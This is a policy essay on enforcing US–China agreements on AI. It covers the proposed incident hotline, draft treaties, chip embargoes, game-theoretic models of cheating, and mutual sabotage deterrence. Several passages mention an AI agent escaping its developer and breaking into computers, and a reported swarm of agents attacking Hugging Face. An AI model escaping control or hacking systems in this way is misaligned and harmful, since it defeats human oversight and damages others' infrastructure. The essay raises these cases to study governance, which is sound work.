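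None of these laws limits the pace of AI development. The legislators who led the work on the state laws have urged the companies to coordinate their pace, because they think this is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The federal government could do more, since it has authority over most of the leading developers, but for now it prefers voluntary arrangements. In June, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). The same week, OpenAI proposed a federal framework built from existing and pending state laws (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

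The US government can act quickly to restrict AI developers. Nolan reports that during the summer, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another model. The government could also enforce a speed limit on every American developer, so the companies would no longer have to police one another. It could not enforce that limit on a Chinese developer that trains its models in China, which is the reason American officials most often give for not slowing their own companies down.

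## What would enforce an AI agreement between states?

A limit on both American and Chinese developers would need an agreement between their governments, which have so far agreed mainly to talk. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on AI and promised a channel for warning each other about incidents. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American government's account, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese account as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

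| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

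Since "super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI, the two governments probably mean the same thing. But neither wording requires anyone to report anything. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November exchange to take place around the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides were going to share methods for testing models. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that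 China's account of the leaders' meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, and that Trump told the wider summit he opposed global rules that could stifle AI.

Bessent did announce one new commitment. In an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But he first said the promise covered "any military decisions" and then only "major" operations. A drone that chose its own targets in a border skirmish would break the first version but might not break the second. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower promise that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

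Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and Britain could put AI safety on the agenda when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 could help an agreement between the United States and China spread to other countries, but it could not enforce one because its declarations are not binding.

### Would anyone use the hotline?

Past hotlines between the US and China have a poor record. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom they interviewed, thinks an AI channel would be easy to set up but doubts that the two sides will use it effectively. The plan also leaves out companies, which will usually be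 the first to know that something has gone wrong.

A government's reasons to send a warning depend on the kind of incident. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company and starts breaking into computers in both the United States and China. Warning China would embarrass the US government, a loss of 2, but a quick Chinese response would spare the United States damage worth 5. Even without a treaty penalty for staying silent, the US government gains by sending the warning if it thinks the chance of such a response is above 40%.

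Now suppose the company catches the agent before it gets out. Reporting this near miss still lowers Washington's payoff by 2 and brings it no direct benefit, although Beijing might learn something worth 3. If both sides always reported their near misses, each would gain 1 per exchange. A government that hid its own while receiving the other's would gain 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and grim trigger can sustain reporting only if δ is at least two thirds. Each side must also be able to notice when the other has hidden something, which is nearly impossible with an accident that harmed nobody outside the building. The channel is therefore likely to carry warnings about emergencies but few of the near misses that engineers could learn the most from.

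### Two draft treaties

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published their draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops development towards superintelligence but lets people keep using existing AI. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and monitor runs above 10^22. They would also have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared data centres that inspectors can monitor.

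Sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24, so someone who kept a permitted cluster at home couldn't do much harm with it. A fixed limit becomes less restrictive as methods improve, so the draft also bans research that would make dangerous models easier to build.

A technical body set up by the coalition would look for breaches, with help from whistleblowers and members' intelligence services. The response could start with trade restrictions and sanctions. If those failed, the draft would allow members to take "protective actions", which include launching cyberattacks on a project, seizing its chips and, in an extreme case, destroying its hardware by military force. Members could also take these actions against countries outside the treaty.

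Such threats are believable against a small country with one illegal data centre, but much less so against the United States or China, because attacking either could start a nuclear war. If one of these two leading members broke the treaty, the practical penalty would probably be the end of the treaty. The draft is therefore strongest against latecomers and depends on the two founders having their own reasons to stay.

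Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (March 2025). The treaty would let development continue but require audits of the models, security and management of projects above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause a project if it found the risk unacceptable.

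A network's power to pause projects depends heavily on its voting rule. Suppose a network has one American and one Chinese institute, and each independently recognises a dangerous project 70% of the time and wrongly condemns a safe one 10% of the time. If either can order a pause, the network stops 91% of dangerous projects and 19% of safe ones. If both must agree, it stops 49% of dangerous projects and 1% of safe ones. Developers would press for requiring agreement, and so would any government whose companies were ahead. In practice, the institutes' judgments wouldn't be independent, because each would be tempted to go easy on its own country's companies and hard on the other's.

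The institutes have no police, so a government would have to carry out a pause order against its own company. Publishing the order would partly make up for this, because everyone could see whether the government had obeyed it, even while outsiders argued about whether the model was dangerous. If the government refused, the other members could impose trade penalties or resume their own projects. Membership is a more basic difficulty. Ten governments and blocs, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, founded a network of institutes in November 2024, but China was not among them. If the network could pause everyone except the main rival, its members would have a reason never to use that power.

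### From incident reports to a halt

Both proposals would require much more than the September agreement does, and the difficulty of enforcing an obligation doesn't rise in proportion to how much it requires.

| Obligation | Gain from cheating | Ease of detection | Likely response | Self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Avoids embarrassment | Easy if the harm spreads, very hard for near misses | Protests, and fewer reports in return | Yes, for harm that spreads |
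| Ban on weapons-related uses | Small for nuclear launch, large for drones in wartime | Hard, because the human's role is a matter of software and procedure | The other side deploys the same weapon | Largely for nuclear launch, not for drones |
| Testing before release | Some weeks of sales | Easy for public models, hard for internal ones | Exclusion from members' markets | Nearly, for public models |
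| Speed limit on AI that improves itself | Large, and growing with time | Very hard | The other side speeds up | No |
| Halt | Largest | Hard, but simpler than a speed limit | The other side restarts | Only if both governments fear disaster more than they want to win |

The ban on weapons-related uses would be easier to keep for nuclear weapons than for drones. A government wants humans to control its nuclear weapons whatever its rival does, so it gives up little by promising this. That is probably why Biden and Xi could make the promise without inspectors. But when an enemy jams the radio link to operators, a drone that doesn't need the link wins the fight, and the side that uses it can later claim that a person approved the strike.

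Testing before release is easier to enforce than its middle position suggests, because governments have domestic reasons to want it. China has required companies to register public generative AI services and assess their security since 2023, and the United States has a voluntary review. Neither was designed to reassure a foreign government, and China's places considerable weight on the political content of answers. Still, a treaty could add a few shared tests to procedures that companies already follow. If a company skipped them, its rivals could buy access to the publicly released model and run the tests themselves.

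The last two obligations, a speed limit and a halt, require a much higher chance of detection. By the earlier formula, if a government loses 30 when caught, a 9% chance of detection is enough to deter a breach worth 3, such as skipping a test. The required chance rises to 67% if exceeding a speed limit is worth 60, and to 75% if breaking a halt is worth 90. These values are illustrative, but the gap between the first percentage and the other two would remain under most plausible values.

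The speed limit is hard to enforce because the gain from breaking it builds up unseen. Suppose a developer's AI triples the pace of its research and the limit forbids using it that way. Six months of hidden use would bring 18 months of progress, putting the developer a year ahead of a rival that obeyed. It could do this without buying more chips or releasing anything, so inspectors would have to find out whether people or AI had been doing the research. METR's staff have been trying to judge this at Anthropic with the company's cooperation. A Chinese laboratory seems unlikely to grant American inspectors the same access soon, or an American laboratory to grant it to Chinese inspectors.

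A halt would require more of states than a speed limit, but it would be easier to inspect. Any large training run would be a breach, whereas under a speed limit inspectors would have to decide how fast is too fast. A halt also leaves fewer permitted activities that could hide cheating. However, breaking a halt would bring the greatest advantage, because everyone else would be standing still. If both governments believed that a race would very likely end in disaster, a halt would become a stag hunt, and shared evidence might be enough to sustain it. At present they clearly don't believe that. According to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is".

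### Chips as a penalty

An agreement on anything near the bottom of the table would need a penalty that works on a great power, and the obvious candidate is cutting off its supply of advanced chips, which depends on unusually few companies. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korean firms supply most of the specialised memory. The United States can't completely cut off a violator on its own, but since 2022 it has persuaded or pressed the other governments to join many of its controls on exports to China.

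Cutting off a violator's chip supply would hurt it slowly, because its existing chips would keep working. A developer that already had 100,000 H100s could still finish a forbidden run of 10^26 operations in a month. If a country planned to double its stock of chips every year and made none of its own, it would have half the chips it had planned to have after one year and a quarter after two. If its own factories could supply half of the planned additions, it would have 75% after one year and 63% after two. So the penalty suits obligations that a country might break over several years, and it gets weaker as the country learns to make its own chips.

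That process is under way. Bessent told his interviewer that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, the company's second tier, and that Chinese buyers have ordered few because they are building their own supply. He also thinks they are many years behind. If he is right, an embargo would still hurt for some time.

Using the controls for rivalry creates a second problem, which would remain even if China never caught up. A threat to withhold something deters only a party that would otherwise receive it. Suppose full access to chips is worth 30 to China, today's restricted access is worth 10, and a secret breach would gain it 10. If a treaty left the present controls in place, a violator would have only 10 to lose, and inspectors would need a 50% chance of catching it. If the treaty restored full access and a breach ended it, the violator would lose 30, and a 25%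 chance would be enough. The United States would therefore have to lift much of its present embargo to have a penalty it could impose later, and China would have to believe that Washington would keep supplying chips as long as China complied. Each new restriction makes that harder to believe. The Commerce Department added new curbs three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see them as a strain on relations.

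The United States should not necessarily have sold China as many chips as it wanted, because a large stockpile would also have weakened the penalty. Renting out computing power would avoid both problems. A Chinese company could train permitted models on chips in, say, Malaysia or the Gulf, and the owner could cut off access the day inspectors confirmed a breach. But the November restrictions also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, so Washington is giving up what would be its quickest penalty.

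The threat also works mostly in one direction, because Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea rely on American protection and would be unlikely to cut off American developers. China's nearest equivalent is restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China refines most of them. It restricted exports last year in response to American tariffs, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September the White House was still working to get shipments back to appropriate levels. Since each side can hurt the other's industry, the two governments could write both threats into one agreement, with a neutral panel to decide when either could be used. Both would first have to stop using the threats for other purposes.

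### Is an agreement worth attempting?

Many analysts think it is too early to discuss penalties, because nobody will sign an agreement. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that states lack the incentives to make one. Of the two powers, the current leader would give up a lead it thinks it can keep, and the follower would accept a limit that might hold it in second place. Voters also rarely reward a government for preventing a disaster.

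This fairly describes a speed limit in 2026, but incentives can change. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a large enough shared danger turns the race into a stag hunt, where each side does best by cooperating if the other does too. Better evidence of the danger can therefore partly replace a penalty, provided both governments accept it. States already have an incentive to give incident warnings, because the benefits outweigh the burden.

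McBride and Thierer raise a different objection, that American leadership should come before a global agreement. Bessent similarly argues that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A lead helps against a model that a rival builds and misuses, but not against one that its own developer fails to control, and the swarm of 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI. The leadership argument is more persuasive as advice on what to concede in a treaty, and when, than as a reason not to have one.

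Others doubt that China's domestic institutions could support a promise. China has no independent courts, free press or opposition party to expose a government that cheats, and an engineer who reported a secret project to foreigners would risk a long prison sentence. By Kant's reasoning, such a state can offer less assurance that it will keep its word. But Beijing has more control over its companies than Washington has, as its registration rules show, so it could probably enforce a limit at home if it chose to, though outsiders can't tell whether it has. This is a good reason to rely on chip counts, sealed devices and resident inspectors, and to give little weight to Chinese whistleblowers, but a weaker reason to refuse to negotiate. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said in October that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua,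 2026, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*). He may be sincere, or China may want rules because they tend to suit whoever is behind. A detailed offer on inspections would be an easy way to find out.

Wagman responds that a pact can work without trust. The missile limits of 1972, which Washington and Moscow could check by satellite, partly support him. Washington's hotline proposal is a smaller example. It came twelve days after three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on a massive scale, which Beijing denied. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the mechanism doesn't require strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable.

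But a pact without trust needs a substitute for it, and for missiles that was satellite monitoring. A few AI obligations can already be checked, because rivals can test a public model and feel the effects of an attack that spreads. States have no comparable way to check a speed limit yet, so Wagman's case holds for the upper rows of the table but remains a hope for the lower ones.

Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, expects deadlock until a crisis forces governments to act. The Cuban missile crisis is a precedent, as Washington and Moscow set up their hotline eight months later, in June 1963, and signed the partial test ban that August. The Hugging Face attack may have had a similar effect on a smaller scale. The United States proposed the alert system two months after it, though officials had been discussing an AI dialogue since May.

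Waiting for a crisis is still a poor plan. The first serious accident might be irreversible, and a frightened government may blame its rival instead of contacting it. Even if a crisis made both governments want an agreement, they would need earlier preparation to reach one quickly. The negotiators of 1963 could sign quickly because they had been arguing about test bans for years and already had seismographs and aircraft that could detect explosions. The equivalent equipment for AI needs years of development, and engineers from both countries need to test it by trying to break it. The two governments could start that work through the existing dialogue without either agreeing to slow down.

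## Can an agreement survive if one party might gain a permanent lead?

A penalty for breaking an agreement works only if somebody can still impose it after the breach. A party that cheats and gains a permanent lead, an advantage so large that rivals can no longer catch up or retaliate, escapes the penalty.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff to enforce a promise, neither can rely on the other's word. Expecting to meet every day for years doesn't make their promises more reliable, because the victim of a successful ambush can't retaliate.

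### How likely must a lead be before cheating pays?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma between the two AI companies, keeping the agreement is worth 30 at δ = 0.9 and an ordinary breach only 14. Suppose a breach also brings a chance w of a permanent lead worth 100, the equivalent of receiving 10 in every later period. The cheat gets 5 at once. From the next period on it has either the lead, worth 90 today, or mutual cheating, worth 9. A breach is therefore worth

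5 + 90w + 9(1 − w) = 14 + 81w

This exceeds 30, and cheating pays, once w is above about 20%.

Patience normally makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it hardly helps here because the lead lasts as long as the cooperation would have. If δ rises to 0.99 and the lead still brings 10 per period, the threshold is 22%, and raising δ further does not increase it.

The risk of disaster makes more difference. If the lead has a 50% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves its holder with nothing, it is worth only 50 on average. A breach is then worth 14 + 36w, and the threshold rises to about 44%.

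| Risk that the lead ends in disaster for its holder | Chance of a lead above which cheating pays |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 25% | 27% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 89% |
| Above about 72% | Cheating never pays |

Whether an agreement holds therefore depends partly on how dangerous the parties believe the prize to be. A company that sees a three-in-four chance that the prize will destroy it will keep the agreement even if it is sure to win the race.

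An agreement can fail because each party acts on its own beliefs. Suppose both governments think a breach has a 30% chance of bringing a permanent lead, but one puts the risk of disaster at 50% and the other at 10%. The less worried government breaks the agreement, even though the other would keep it. If the more worried government foresees this, it has little reason to hold back either, so the agreement survives only if the less worried party is still worried enough to comply. Neither government can see what the other really believes, and one that plans to cheat has good reason to sound worried.

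Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that a party that doesn't believe in the danger may rush ahead whatever the others do, and may not want a slowdown even if everyone observes it. Agreeing about the danger may not be enough to prevent cheating. In one of Carlsmith's examples, rushing to build superintelligence first carries a 50% chance of human extinction, compared with 10% if neither side rushes. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by one's own side is worth 1, and a shared world is worth halfway between 1 and the value of a world led by the rival. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5, and joint restraint is better only if a world led by the rival is worth more than about 0.11. A government that thinks losing is almost as bad as extinction would cheat, even if it agreed about the risks.

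In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials will reason this way and accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. By contrast, when Manhattan Project scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

### Why a rising power cannot promise restraint

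A possible lead can also destroy an agreement before anyone has cheated. A state that expects its rival to become much stronger may attack while it still can, although both would prefer a settlement. The rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength, but its rival knows that the rising state will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

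*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds that a large, rapid shift in power is the basic cause of preventive wars, surprise attacks and fights over strategic territory. Suppose two states share an output of 1 in each period. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, all present and future output is worth 10. A war would destroy a fifth of it and give the winner the rest, worth 8. Each state has an even chance of winning today, but next period state A's AI will raise A's chance to 90%.

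State B can expect 4 from fighting now. If it waits, the most A can give it today is the whole of today's output, worth 1. After that, A could expect 7.2 from a war and won't accept less in a deal. That leaves B at most 2.8 of the total of 10, worth about 2.5 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most about 3.5 to B, so it attacks, even though a permanent even split would have given each state 5.

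The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If A's chance of winning rose to 70% next period and 90% the period after, A could give B two periods' output before reaching full strength. B could then get up to 4.2 by waiting, more than it expects from a war.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. Nobody could hold a country with a decisive advantage to promises it made before it had one. Its rivals might welcome the technology if the country could guarantee to share the benefits, but it cannot. The essay gives a country that develops superintelligence alone a more than 50% chance of gaining such an advantage. That is a guess, but a useful one for the company example. At exactly 50%, a company with a 40% chance of developing superintelligence alone would gain by cheating.

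### What models of the race predict

Researchers have used several models to study how much safety competitors give up when no agreement restrains them. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds a rival's success. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

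With enmity at the maximum and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, better information about capabilities usually does too, because a team that learns it is weak cuts safety to improve its chances, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. But if enmity is half as strong and capabilities differ by at most 0.5, showing two teams each other's capability lowers the risk from 78% to 67%. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if skill matters far more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team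 that cut safety.

The highest score always wins in this model, but in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the weaker of two states sometimes wins. The paper varies how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety then does more to improve a state's chance of winning. Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, it tends to reduce the danger, because states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

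Not knowing a rival's strength can speed up an arms race. In the 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it had 40 when it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4.

A close race can be less dangerous than a lopsided one. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If they are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, it risks deploying an unsafe version while it is behind, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. The paper also finds that making a technology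 safer can backfire by encouraging states to use it more recklessly.

These models include no agreement that inspections could protect, so they are a better argument against publishing a ranking during an open race than against checking compliance with a limit. They seem to count against inspections because inspectors reveal how close the rivals are, but an inspector could confirm that both sides are below the limit without telling either side how far the other has got.

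### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues propose stopping a bid for dominance while its victims can still act. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival racing towards superintelligence would sabotage the project. It would begin with spying and covert damage to training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on cooling or power. It would launch missiles at data centres only if those measures failed.

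In their view, states are already in this position because big data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. To keep the threat under control, they want governments to explain their escalation steps in advance, put data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services.

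Sabotage would lower w in the earlier calculation. If a breach would otherwise have a 60% chance of bringing a permanent lead, saboteurs who stopped two attempts in three would cut that chance to 20%, about the point where cheating is no longer worthwhile. But they would need good intelligence, and critics doubt they would have it.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are poor guides to AI progress. A country stockpiling chips for a national cloud service might appear to be racing, while a breakthrough in methods might go unseen. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed far less computing power than rival American models. Monitoring is also harder because work is spread over many laboratories, and spies who watch a rival's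 progress can also steal from it.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one large project in fifty is a bid for dominance, and an intelligence service recognises 90% of real bids but mistakes 5% of innocent projects for bids. Nearly three quarters of its alarms would then be false. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. Their points are fair, but a government that has committed to attack when it sees a bid for dominance has more reason to act on a false alarm than one that has not.

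Critics also worry about escalation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warn that states might attack too early because of bad intelligence. They add that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow the project, make its owner spend money on protection, and push it towards less risky methods. In their view, the aggressor is the state that seeks dominance, and sabotage is self-defence, much like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because China or the United States could respond with nuclear weapons and Iran could not.

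Whether the threat of sabotage deters a state depends on what the state would get by stopping. In the company example, a company that cheats and fails ends up with 14, but it could have had 30 by cooperating. Sabotage therefore deters best when there is already an agreement worth keeping. The critics are right about deterrence when a state that stops would fall behind and get nothing in return.

Timing is the hardest problem. The main red line in the proposal is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. David Abecassis argues that the step from there to superintelligence could take days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections would allow earlier red lines. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* still finds that the original proposal doesn't meet the conditions for stable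 deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, contrasts the proposal with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is an unmistakable trigger.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where that line lies. But a national blackout would be obvious, whereas companies hand research over to AI gradually, so a rival may find no clear point at which an attack becomes justified.

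### Could AI give anyone a permanent lead?

The argument that one party could gain a permanent lead depends on AI that improves itself. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that anyone could get far enough ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart.

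A short lead in AI research may not become permanent. Suppose the follower is six months behind and automation makes research ten times as fast. By the time the follower automates its own research, the leader has made five years' progress at the old pace. The follower then covers the same ground in the next six months, so if the speed-up stays at ten, it remains six months behind by the calendar. The lead becomes permanent only if each advance speeds up the next one enough to widen the gap, or if the leader uses those months to stop the follower, for example by disabling its computers or its nuclear forces.

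The public evidence from 2026 doesn't settle how strong the speed-up is, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's October assessment. Other evidence suggests that rivals can follow quickly. Better methods can replace much computing power, as Anthropic's recent models show, and methods spread more easily than chips. Rivals can also copy models, as American agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing, though copying will become harder if developers keep their strongest models for internal use. A permanent lead therefore looks possible but far from assured, and even a 20% chance of one can be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

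Governments may race because they believe a permanent lead is possible, whether or not it is. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should instead prepare to withstand a rival's advances, with more resilient AI infrastructure and defences against new AI-enabled weapons. Another RAND paper suggests that countries that don't develop advanced AI first could pull ahead later if they handle its disruptions better. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. Resilience helps an agreement because it makes a lead less valuable. If the lead in the company example were worth 60 instead of 100, cheating would be the better choice only if the chance of gaining the lead were above about 36%.

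A slower race would help too. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for a verified slowdown between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the group wants companies in several countries to advance together over about a decade and be open about everything except their model weights. Powell's argument supports the idea, because rivals can adjust more easily to a gradual shift in power than to a sudden one.

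The leader could also compensate the laggard for holding back. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. An AI leader might be tempted to stop sharing once the laggard had fallen too far behind to respond. Trading in small instalments would be safer, because the laggard could still resume its own programme if the leader stopped sharing.

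## Can a government or a company bind its successors?

An agreement can fail even if nobody planned to cheat, because the leaders who have to keep it face different choices from the leaders who made it. Economists use the term time inconsistency when a plan that is best today will no longer be best for whoever must carry it out later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the example of a government that wants to keep people off a flood plain and announces that it will never build defences there. If people build houses there anyway, defending them becomes the best policy. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for dams it never wanted. This can happen even if the officials are neither selfish nor weak, because they choose the best policy for each situation as it arises and overlook how people's expectation of that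 choice helped to create the situation.

Suppose a government has an AI model that would speed up medical research but could also help people design weapons. It promises to keep the model off the market for ten years, and in return a rival government closes its own project, which would take three years to rebuild. The rival's restraint is worth 10 to the first country, and releasing the model is worth 4.

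| What happens | Payoff to the first country |
|---|---|
| The rival closes its project and the model stays restricted | 10 |
| The rival closes its project and a successor then releases the model | 14 |
| The rival expects a release and keeps its project going | 4 |

The government that makes the promise prefers 10 to 4, so it means to keep it. Its successor takes office after the rival has closed its project and will leave office before the rival can rebuild it. The successor therefore gets 14 by releasing the model and 10 by keeping the promise, so it releases the model. If the rival expects this, it never closes its project, and the first country gets 4. The promise is believable only if something reduces the successor's payoff from release by more than 4. A successor who valued release at 7 would need a stronger restraint, so whoever designs the restraint has to guess how tempted later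 leaders will be.

### What a new government inherits

A new government inherits its predecessors' treaties, even those it opposes. Under Article 26 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty in force binds its parties, and the party is the state, whoever governs it. But the Convention gives states several ways out of a treaty.

Article 54 lets a state leave on whatever terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the members agree. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that no member may leave unless the members meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state leaving under either exception must give twelve months' notice. Article 62 lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the members did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the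 change radically transforms the duties that remain.

Courts read Article 62 narrowly. In 1997, the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use it to escape a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams, although communism had since collapsed in both countries. A government that wanted to leave an AI treaty because the technology had moved faster than expected would probably fail too, since fear of rapid progress would have been the reason for the treaty.

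Leaving a treaty often requires less domestic approval than joining one. An American president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, but presidents have left treaties without asking for it. Helfer, a law professor at Duke University, notes that in most countries the executive decides on withdrawal alone.

States leave treaties more often than lawyers once assumed. Scholars had largely ignored the subject before *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005), which counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or about 26 a year across all countries. *La dénonciation des traités* (Couveinhes Matsumoto 2022) calls that total impressive. A narrower count for 1945 to 2010 gives 572 unilateral exits and 74,255 ratifications, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications. By either measure, most states stay in most treaties, although many of those treaties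 require little of them.

A serious agreement to limit AI development would need precise terms and outside inspectors. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* finds that states are more likely to leave treaties with precise terms and treaties that delegate authority to an outside body, while provisions for settling disputes may make exit less likely. The link between precision and exit may exist partly because demanding treaties contain more precise rules and also give states more reason to leave, so vaguer wording wouldn't necessarily keep states in.

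The political scientist Averell Schmidt finds that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. They do so because they experienced the withdrawal themselves, so countries outside the treaty may hardly react.

### Four exits

American presidents ended three important arms agreements between 2001 and 2019 and let a fourth lapse in 2026.

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. It limited missile defences and had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001. The day after the treaty ended, Russia abandoned START II, a treaty on multi-warhead missiles that had not yet taken effect. But the two countries had just signed another treaty cutting their deployed warheads,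 and inspections under the older START I continued until 2009. For years the American withdrawal seemed to have done little harm. Then, in 2018, Vladimir Putin unveiled several new weapons designed to get past American defences and described them as a response to the withdrawal.

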